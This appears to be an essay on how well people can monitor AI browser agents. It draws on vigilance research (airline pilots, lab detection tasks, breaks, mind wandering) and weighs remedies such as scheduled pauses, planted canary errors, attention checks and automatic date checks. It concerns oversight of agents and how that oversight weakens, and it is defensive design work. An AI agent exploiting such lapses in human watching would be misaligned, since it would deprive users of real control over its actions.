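A watch can be shorter than the session, because it ends when the user turns to something else. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 16 employees of a large technology company to behave as they normally would while waiting for an agent to build a small web tool or generate video clips, and recorded what they did.

With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. People left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35 percent of the waiting time on other tabs. They therefore watched for at most 65 percent of the time, and probably less. Some left the browser, which the researchers counted separately, and one stayed on the agent's tab while using a phone.

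These agents did not operate a browser. People switched away much more when the agent was making a video and the screen mostly showed a spinner than when they could see code accumulating. A live browser view offers more to look at than a spinner, so its users may stay longer. Still, people in this study found something else to do after only a minute or so of waiting.

The same study also shows that the open tab can be a misleading measure of what people are watching. When the researchers added a side panel for asking questions and exploring ideas, people spent only 13 percent of the time on other tabs, but many said they paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code.

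How often people stop an agent also doesn't clearly show whether they are watching it. Yang, in a post also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, reports that users stopped Perplexity Computer in 3.7 percent of sessions, compared with 3.4 percent for ordinary searches, which took seconds. Yang takes this as a sign of trust, but it could also mean that few people were watching. Claude Code's experienced users interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns and newer ones in 5 percent, which Anthropic considers a sign of active monitoring. But about one in six interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can notice that an agent is slow without following its work.

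Someone who keeps looking away splits a 20-minute session into many short watches. This may well prevent a vigilance decrement, but only by leaving parts of the session unwatched.

### What a decline would cost in five minutes

When people do watch, the case for short sessions rests on the classic time course, in which half of the loss occurs in about the first 15 minutes. To estimate how much a user would gain by finishing early, assume that the user detects 85 percent of errors at the start, that detection falls exponentially toward 65 percent, and that half of this fall occurs in the first 15 minutes. None of these three numbers was measured in people watching an agent, and the total loss of 20 points is twice the average in Teichner's pooled studies.

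After t minutes, the detection rate in percent is

D(t) = 65 + 20 × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-time, the number of minutes in which half of the remaining loss occurs. The average over a session of T minutes is

A(T) = 65 + 20 × h × (1 − 2^(−T/h)) ÷ (T × ln 2)

With a half-time of 15 minutes, average detection is about 83 percent over a 5-minute session and 76 percent over a 30-minute one. The decline lowers the average by only two points in the shorter session, compared with nine in the longer one.

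The benefit depends heavily on the half-time. Detection fell much faster in some experiments, so the last column of the table shows the results for a half-time of three minutes, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Length of session | Average detection, half-time of 15 minutes | Average detection, half-time of 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 84% | 82% |
| 5 minutes | 83% | 77% |
| 15 minutes | 79% | 71% |
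| 30 minutes | 76% | 68% |

If vigilance declines at the faster rate, a five-minute session is almost as bad as a half-hour session at the slower rate. Only the 90-second task is fairly safe at either rate.

The averages also assume that an error is equally likely at every moment. In a grocery order, the most consequential action is placing the order, which comes last. With the slower decline, detection at the end of a 30-minute session is 70 percent, compared with a session average of 76 percent. Long sessions may also produce more errors later. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after 30 minutes or an hour, a coding agent "starts doing random things". If that is common, errors become more frequent as the user becomes less likely to notice them. In a five-minute session the timing matters less, because detection is still 81 percent at the end.

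### Sixteen airline pilots

Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, studied professionals who monitored for about as long as many agent sessions last. They put 16 active Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator at NASA. Each served as the "pilot monitoring", who keeps watch while a colleague flies, for three flight segments averaging 16.5 minutes each.

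Airlines require the monitoring pilot to call out as the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude. Each participant had nine callouts to make, three per segment. Two data points were lost. The pilots missed 35 of the remaining 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made all nine.

Casner and Schooler then compared the first, second and third callouts in each segment. If the pilots' vigilance had declined, they should have missed the third callout most often, since it came in the last seconds of the segment. The researchers found no significant difference. Schooler recalls in UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?* that the team had expected performance to worsen with time and was surprised by how many callouts the pilots missed.

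Other duties accounted for some of the misses. The success rate was 82 percent (93 of 113) when the pilot was neither talking nor handling the equipment as a callout came due, and 42 percent (11 of 26) when the pilot was busy with something else. The researchers did not assign these interruptions at random, so busy moments may also have been harder in other ways. Distraction can't explain all the misses, because 20 of the 35 came when the pilot had no visible competing task.

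The experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. In 36 percent of their answers (114 of 318), their thoughts were unrelated to the flight. During arrivals, when one altitude followed directly after another, pilots who next reported being on task had made 91 percent of their callouts, compared with 68 percent for those who reported thinking about something else.

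The pattern reversed during approaches, at 70 and 92 percent. Approaches included idle periods between instructions from air traffic control, when the pilots did most of their mind wandering. An agent's pauses between bursts of action give someone watching the browser similar breaks. But a pilot knows the break is over when the controller calls, whereas an agent usually resumes without any signal.

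Watching someone else work seems to have encouraged mind wandering by itself. When the autopilot did most of the flying, both pilots were largely supervising it, yet participants reported unrelated thoughts 21 percent of the time when their official role was flying and 41 percent when it was monitoring. Someone who delegates an order to an agent is in the monitoring role from the start.

### A low level with no visible decline

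Interruptions and wandering thoughts may explain the pilots' results, since both caused misses and neither became more common as a segment went on. Pilots were busy with other duties in about 22 percent of the checks throughout a segment, so they rarely monitored for more than a few minutes without interruption. Their minds were at least as likely to wander at the beginning of a segment as later. Casner and Schooler suggest that laboratory participants need time to learn how seldom a task requires their attention, while experienced pilots already know and can start daydreaming at once. Regular users of a browser agent may also know how seldom it requires their attention.

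A process that causes misses at a steady rate lowers detection throughout a session but doesn't make it decline over time. The pilots missed a quarter of their callouts, and on this account they would have missed the same share in a five-minute segment.

The evidence for the flat curve is much weaker than the evidence for the low level. Only about 47 callouts were available at each of the three positions, so a standard test would have detected a true drop from 80 percent success on the first callout to 70 percent on the third only about one time in five. The drop would have had to be about 25 points for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. These estimates treat the callouts as independent, although those made by the same pilot may be related. The decline assumed in the table, with a half-time of 15 minutes, amounts to only 11 points over 16.5 minutes, so this study would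 probably have missed it.

A very fast decline could also have been mostly over before the comparison began. If the first callout came five minutes into a segment and the decline had a half-time of three minutes, detection would already have fallen by 14 of the 20 points, and the remaining drop would be too small to find. The high rate of mind wandering at the outset makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The regular questions may also have kept the pilots more alert, which would have flattened the curve.

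The 25 percent miss rate doesn't predict how often browser users will miss an agent's errors either. Pilots knew that callouts were coming, on average every five or six minutes, and had made them throughout their careers. An agent's errors are rarer and less predictable, which should make them easier to miss. But a pilot who saw the altitude and forgot to speak also counted as missing the callout, so part of the 25 percent may reflect forgetting to act rather than failing to notice.

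### Several short sessions in a day

A user who places six five-minute orders in a day watches for half an hour in total. The more the user recovers between orders, the more this resembles six separate short watches rather than one long one.

The earlier calculation can put limits on the difference. With a half-time of 15 minutes, average detection across the six orders is 83 percent if the user recovers completely at each break. If the user doesn't recover at all, it is 76 percent, the same as in a single 30-minute session. If each break restores half of what the user has lost by then, it is about 81 percent. With a half-time of three minutes, the average is 77 percent with complete recovery, 68 percent with none and 73 percent with half.

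Since rest helped in Mackworth's clock test, the lowest figures are probably too low for orders spread over a day. They are more realistic for someone who sends each request as soon as the last order is finished, because that person would be keeping one continuous watch even though the software would record six sessions.

Time away from the agent isn't necessarily rest. While waiting, the people in the study by Pu and colleagues answered email, shopped and reviewed code, and one said it all added up to "stress or noise". A user who fills the gaps between orders this way may start the next order no more rested than before.

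The pilots could have provided direct evidence on this. Each flew for about four and a half hours, with a long lunch break, and completed 13 segments, some of which were for a separate study of flying skills. But Casner and Schooler combined the three monitoring segments and reported results only by position within a segment, so the results don't show whether pilots did worse in the last segment than in the first.

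Starting a new session should reduce some causes of missed errors more readily than others. The user's memory of the request is the easiest to restore, because they have just typed "Thursday" again. Tiredness should ease with a real break. But complacency and reluctance to interrupt can carry over between sessions, so a run of short, successful orders could leave a user rested but less inclined to check the next one.

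### Separate answers for the decline and the starting level

A user who watches one simple task for a minute or two probably avoids most of the vigilance decrement. In the calculation, this is true even with a fast decline, as long as the user starts fresh. Five minutes is also short enough if detection falls at the classic rate, but not if it falls as fast as it does with some demanding displays. Tasks of 15 to 30 minutes are common enough to plan for, and they are too long for someone who watches throughout to avoid the decrement. The pilots' flat results don't change this, because other duties kept interrupting their watch and the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

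Short sessions do not raise the starting detection rate. With the slower decline, a user misses about 17 of every 100 errors in five-minute sessions, and would miss 15 even without any decline. Halving the session to two and a half minutes would prevent only one of the 17 misses. Raising the starting rate from 85 to 90 percent, with the same decline afterwards, would prevent five.

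## Explanations of the decline and the remedies they suggest

When a task takes the agent 20 minutes, the user can't keep the session short and needs another way to stay attentive. The best one depends on why detection declines, which researchers disagree about. Some of their explanations call for opposite remedies. If watching exhausts people, they need less to do, but if it bores them, they need more.

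According to Klein and Feltmate, Norman Mackworth found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. These results didn't settle what causes the decline. The effect of the break suggests exhaustion and the effect of the telephone call suggests boredom, but feedback is not an obvious cure for either. Klein and Feltmate think that each of the main explanations is partly true and that several often apply at once.

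### Exhaustion and rest

According to resource theory, telling signals from harmless events draws on a limited mental capacity, and constant watching uses it up faster than it can recover. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued against researchers' usual assumption that watching takes little effort and that people become less alert because they have too little stimulation. They drew on studies of task types, perceived workload, brain activity and stress.

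*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) reports some of the best-known evidence. In the experiment, 64 students inspected pictures of electronic parts for 50 minutes. Each part was a large dot with a smaller dot on either side, and it counted as damaged if one of the small dots was too far from the large one. A new part appeared every three seconds, and one in 20 was damaged.

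Half of the students pressed a key for damaged parts. The other half pressed it for every good part and did not press it for damaged ones, a version that other psychologists had designed to make responses automatic and "mindless". Detection declined in both groups. Both groups also rated the workload toward the top of a standard scale, far higher than people who had sorted playing cards, and reported more worry and distress.

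These ratings show that watching feels like hard work, but not that a mental resource runs out, because forcing oneself to look at something dull may also take effort. The students who watched scored lower than the card sorters on engagement, which combines energy, motivation and concentration, but this fits boredom as well as exhaustion. The watchers had also worked for 50 minutes, and the card sorters for four.

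Critics often call resource theory circular because it can explain any decline if worse performance is the only sign that a resource has run out. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, add that the theory doesn't fully explain why performance can drop so soon or recover so quickly after a brief break. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards can also improve performance for a short time, which would be odd if the capacity were exhausted. They suggest that the brain may keep a reserve of stored sugar and draw on it when the task seems worth it, but researchers have yet to test this properly.

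Evidence for the similar idea that willpower runs out is weak. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people and found that an earlier self-control task had almost no effect on a later one. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) objects to equating this idea with resource theory, because resource theory concerns specific capacities, such as memory for locations, rather than general willpower.

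This distinction implies that the less a break uses the capacities the main task needs, the more it should help. To test this, Helton and Russell had 521 students watch ovals flash on a screen 50 times a minute and press a key when one appeared slightly farther from the center than usual. After three and a half minutes, each student did one of five things for 106 seconds and then watched the ovals for another 106 seconds. The table compares the periods just before and just after the interruption.

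| Activity during the interruption | Sensitivity (A′) before | Sensitivity (A′) after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting, with a countdown | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a particular letter | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering locations | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| Continuing to watch the ovals | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

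Rest helped most, continuing helped least, and the other activities fell between them, as resource theory predicted. The average A′ had been 0.900 at the start, so rest seems to have brought people back to their original level. But A′ can change when people become more or less cautious, so sensitivity may not have recovered. The students also watched for less than two minutes after the break, which is too short to show how long the benefit lasts.

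The countdown may have been important because, as Helton and Russell point out, people who don't know when a break will end have to keep watching for the end, which makes the break another vigilance task. A browser agent's pauses between bursts of action are poor rest for the same reason. A product could give viewers real rest by stopping the agent for a stated time and showing a countdown.

Such breaks might not need to be long. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Jenkins (1958) in which people watched a clock-like device and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As the session went on, they detected fewer signals on the device and responded to the light more slowly. Interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced both changes. On that schedule, the agent would have to stop during each break to avoid acting unwatched, which would add 90 seconds to a 20-minute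 grocery order.

The benefit also has a ceiling. Even a break that restored the user completely would only bring detection back to its starting level.

### Boredom and something to do

Underload theories hold that a monotonous task gives the mind too little to work on, so attention drifts, often to the person's own thoughts. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people reported more unrelated thoughts as the task went on, and others in which people performed better when researchers made the task more varied or engaging.

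In 2011, Ariga and Lleras suggested a version of this in which the goal of the task fades from the mind, much as people stop noticing the feel of their clothes, and briefly switching to another goal should refresh it. They tested this on 84 people with a repetitive 50-minute task, according to the University of Illinois' *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find*. One group memorized four digits beforehand and had to respond whenever one of them appeared, which happened twice, and their performance did not decline. Performance declined among people who did the task without any digits, people who memorized digits but never saw them during the task, and people who saw the digits but had been told to ignore them.

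*Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (Helton and Russell, 2012) found no such benefit among 498 people doing a visual vigilance task. Some briefly switched to another task, some received cues unrelated to the vigilance task that were meant to return their attention to it, and others had neither. Sensitivity declined and responses slowed by about the same amount in every group, and a statistical comparison favored the conclusion that the switches and cues made no difference. Each team got the result its own theory predicted, but Helton and Russell's sample was about six times as large.

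A longer change of task may be more useful. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (2025), Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki showed 45 students a long series of digits and asked them to press a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, some watched a landscape film for three minutes, some did a different attention test, and the rest continued without a break. Accuracy dropped reliably only in the group that had no break. Each group had 13 to 17 people, and the benefit of the film over no break was not statistically clear.

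Mind wandering increased in all three groups, with or without a break. The break preserved accuracy without reducing mind wandering, which suggests that mind wandering wasn't the only cause of the decline. Attention still mattered, since accuracy was 94 percent just before people reported being on task and 89 percent just before they reported being off it.

Underload theories also do not easily explain the results of Helton and Russell's rest condition. People watched a countdown during the rest, which is hardly more stimulating than remembering letters, yet it helped more. Helton and Russell concede that people may have daydreamed during the rest and found it a relief, but this would not explain why the other activities ranked as they did in how much they helped.

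If boredom causes the decline, one remedy is to give the user something to do that is part of checking the agent. An unrelated task such as answering email would be a poor choice, because people in the flight simulator monitored the gauges badly when they also had to steer and manage fuel. For example, the agent could stop after each section of the shopping list and have the user tick off what is in the basket. The user would then have to compare the page with the request, which passive watching doesn't require.

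Asking the user to approve every action would also give them something to do. This resembles the version of Grier's task in which students pressed a key for each good part. Detection still fell in that group, but less than in the group that pressed only for damaged parts. The students who pressed for good parts also wrongly failed to press for about 16 percent of them, while the other group wrongly rejected 3 percent.

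Dillard, Boles and colleagues (2011) suggest in *The SART Task Does Not Promote Mindlessness in Vigilance Performance* that people who hold back like this are briefly resting from pressing the key, rather than suspecting a fault. With an agent that waits for approval, such a rest only delays the work. The greater danger is that people press "approve" out of habit, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue". Yan's participants let through roughly 40 percent of excessive actions even when the software prompted them about each one.

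Letting the user set the pace may be less tiresome. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people do better on vigilance tasks when they control how fast events appear. A live view could let the user slow the agent down or step through a burst of actions one at a time, though few users may want to slow down an agent that is already slow.

### More rewarding things to do

In 2013, Kurzban and colleagues proposed that people's mental capacity stays constant, but that they continually, and mostly without realizing it, weigh the benefit of the current task against whatever else they could be doing. Hemmerich and colleagues apply this opportunity-cost model to vigilance. On this view, the user stops watching because something else has come to seem more worthwhile.

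If the model is right, the decline could be steeper at home than in a laboratory. The students in Grier's study had to hand over their watches and phones before they sat down in a sound chamber. Someone watching a browser agent at home has a phone within reach and can open other websites on the same screen.

Under the model, rewards should help, but the evidence is mixed. Trach (2025) cites an experiment by Esterman and colleagues in which people who could earn money or finish early were more accurate and responded more consistently, and says that later studies replicated similar effects. But Robison (2018) found that neither money nor early release improved performance. People who could leave early reported feeling more motivated and alert, and their minds wandered less, so even an increase in motivation may not improve detection.

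Results like these are also hard to use as evidence against the model, because a reward that works can be said to have made the task worthwhile, while one that fails may have been too small. To predict when attention will drift, researchers would need to measure how much people value the task and its alternatives. The model also doesn't readily explain why jumping spiders respond less as a task goes on. Caffeine reduced this decline, according to Klein and Feltmate, and if alertness plays a similar role in people, rewards are only part of the explanation.

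High stakes may help people stay vigilant. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people inspecting mammograms did not lose their ability to detect cancer over time. But reading mammograms differs from watching a clock hand in many ways besides importance, so the stakes may not be the reason.

A company can't easily make a grocery order more important to the user, and Mackworth's experience suggests that telling people to pay attention achieves little. More precise instructions might work better. Strayer, Robison and Unsworth (2023) found that specific and difficult goals reduced lapses and lessened the effects of time on task. A product could ask users to check the date, the address and the total before the agent pays, instead of telling them to monitor it. This goal is specific but not difficult, so the experiment doesn't directly show that it would work. This request might also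 lead users to overlook other details, such as the box that permits substitutes.

### Expecting fewer errors

A watcher may also report fewer signals because they have learned how rare signals are. In 1955 the psychologist James Deese suggested that watchers keep a kind of running average of what they have seen and use it to predict what comes next. Others later proposed that people adjust how often they report signals to roughly match how often signals occur. Participants tend to expect too many signals at first, so they should report them less often as the watch goes on. Klein and Feltmate describe Craig's (1978) analysis of 30 published studies, which strongly supported this account.

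Suppose an agent makes four errors among 200 correct actions. A user who catches 80 percent of errors and stops 2 percent of correct actions will stop the agent about seven times, for three errors and four false alarms, which is nearly twice the number of errors. If the user becomes more reluctant to stop the agent, until the number of stops matches the number of errors, but keeps the same sensitivity (d′ of 2.9), the hit rate falls to about 67 percent and the false alarms fall to one or two, so the user catches fewer errors without being tired or bored.

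Expectancy explains growing caution better than the other theories do, and recent experiments suggest that caution is one of the main causes of the decline. It explains lapses less easily, and it doesn't explain why rest helps, since people shouldn't forget in half an hour how rare the signals were. In Mackworth and Taylor's experiments with a moving clock hand, sensitivity fell even when people knew how the signals were distributed, so wrong expectations can't account for every decline.

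Feedback should correct a watcher's expectations, and it helped in Mackworth's tests and in the experiment by Robison, Flores and Rudd. A browser agent can't offer the same feedback, because software that could detect the errors a user missed could have corrected them itself.

Planted errors would avoid this problem. The software would occasionally make a deliberate mistake, such as choosing Wednesday, and check whether the user noticed. If the user missed it, the software would correct the date before placing the order and explain what had happened. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call such errors canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of watcher or retraining.

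The earlier calculation for an ideal watcher gives a rough idea of how many planted errors it would take to change a user's expectations. That calculation was based on 13 real errors in 100 orders, with misses and false alarms counted as equally bad.

| Planted errors per 100 orders | Hit rate | Real errors caught, out of 13 | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 41% | 5 | 3 |
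| 117 | 64% | 8 | 17 |

Ten planted errors would help the user catch about one more real error. To double the number caught, the software would have to plant more than one error per order, which few users would tolerate. This calculation includes only the effect of planted errors on caution. They might also reduce lapses by giving the user something to find, and that could be the greater benefit.

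Results from planted errors can also be falsely reassuring. A user who catches only half of all errors still has a one in eight chance of catching three planted ones in a row. Wrong products are easier to plant than omissions, so a good score may be weak evidence that the user would catch the errors that are hardest to see. Users who know about the tests might mistake a real error for a planted one and wait for the software to fix it.

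### Pauses, checks and shifts

Few of these remedies have been tested on people who oversee AI agents. Researchers have tested approval prompts, ways of dividing the work and displays of what an agent has done. No published study seems to have tested inactivity pauses, attention checks, scheduled breaks or planted errors on people watching a live browser view. The case for them rests on results from laboratory tasks and on reasoning about how watching an agent differs from those tasks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also propose their list without reporting tests of it.

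Pausing the agent when the user is inactive, as watch mode did in Operator, keeps it from making mistakes during a detected absence, so the user misses nothing. This remedy doesn't follow from any of the explanations, because it doesn't rest the user, make the task more interesting or correct their expectations. It irritates careful readers when it interrupts them, and it falsely reassures a company that counts any mouse movement as supervision.

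An attention check would require more of the user, and its effect probably depends on the question. A message such as "Are you still watching?" resembles the cues that made no difference in Helton and Russell's 2012 experiment. A response would show that someone is there, but people can dismiss the message without looking at the page. A question such as "Which evening has the agent chosen?" makes the user find the date and gives them a chance to notice the mistake. However, it would irritate people if it appeared often, and it would draw their attention to the date and away from the rest of the page.

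Shifts and rotation follow most directly from the exhaustion explanation, though a change of work might also relieve boredom. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose sharing long or high-stakes jobs among several people, and moving people between tasks or between doing a task with AI and without it. This could suit a company whose staff supervise agents all day, but someone using an agent to order groceries usually has nobody to take over.

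The research doesn't establish a single best shift length. Sharpe and Tyndall cite studies in which trained lifeguards became markedly less vigilant within ten minutes, while Mackworth's best-known result concerns the first half hour. Very short shifts create another problem, because each new watcher has to learn what the user asked for. Even a rested watcher can't recognise that Wednesday is the wrong day for an order without knowing that it was meant for Thursday.

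Software could also look for signs that a watcher needs relief. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as many actions as before. They warn that such tracking amounts to workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. The same pattern could also appear if the agent had improved or the user had learned where to look. Once people know the software measures review time, they can leave a page open longer without reading it.

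### Calling the user at chosen moments

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that no amount of training or motivation will make people watch perfectly, and that designers should stop building systems that depend on perfect watching. Instead, software could handle routine monitoring and leave people to interpret what it finds. For a browser agent, this would mean letting the user do something else and calling them back before consequential steps or when something looks wrong.

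Software may be well suited to catching the grocery error. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgment, and whether the order is for Thursday is a matter of fact. A separate program could compare the date on the payment page with the user's request every time without getting tired. It would be less useful when the user hasn't specified a detail, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy.

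Confirmations already work partly this way, and they have more evidence from agents and their users than any other remedy. The results show that calling the user is not enough, because the user must also stop the error. Suppose the software calls the user before 92 percent of the errors that matter, the rate at which Operator asked for confirmation when it should have. If the user then stops 60 percent of those errors, roughly as Yan's participants did when they judged every action, that is 55 percent of all the errors that matter.

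Perfect alerts would raise that figure only to 60 percent. If the alerts stayed the same but the user stopped 80 percent of the errors they were alerted to, the figure would be 74 percent. A company in this position would gain more by making errors easier to recognise, for example by showing "You asked for Thursday" beside "Wednesday", than by alerting the user to more errors.

More alerts could do harm, because each unnecessary one interrupts the user and makes the next seem less likely to matter. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI, so a company might be tempted to remove alerts that work. Users can also turn alerts off where the product allows it.

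A user who depends on alerts has no reason to look when one fails to fire. In this example, the software gives no warning before 8 percent of the errors. A user watching the live view might have caught some of them, but one answering email will probably catch none. More reliable alerts make it seem more sensible to stop watching between them, so the user is less likely to see the agent tick the box for substitutes on a page that the software classifies as routine.
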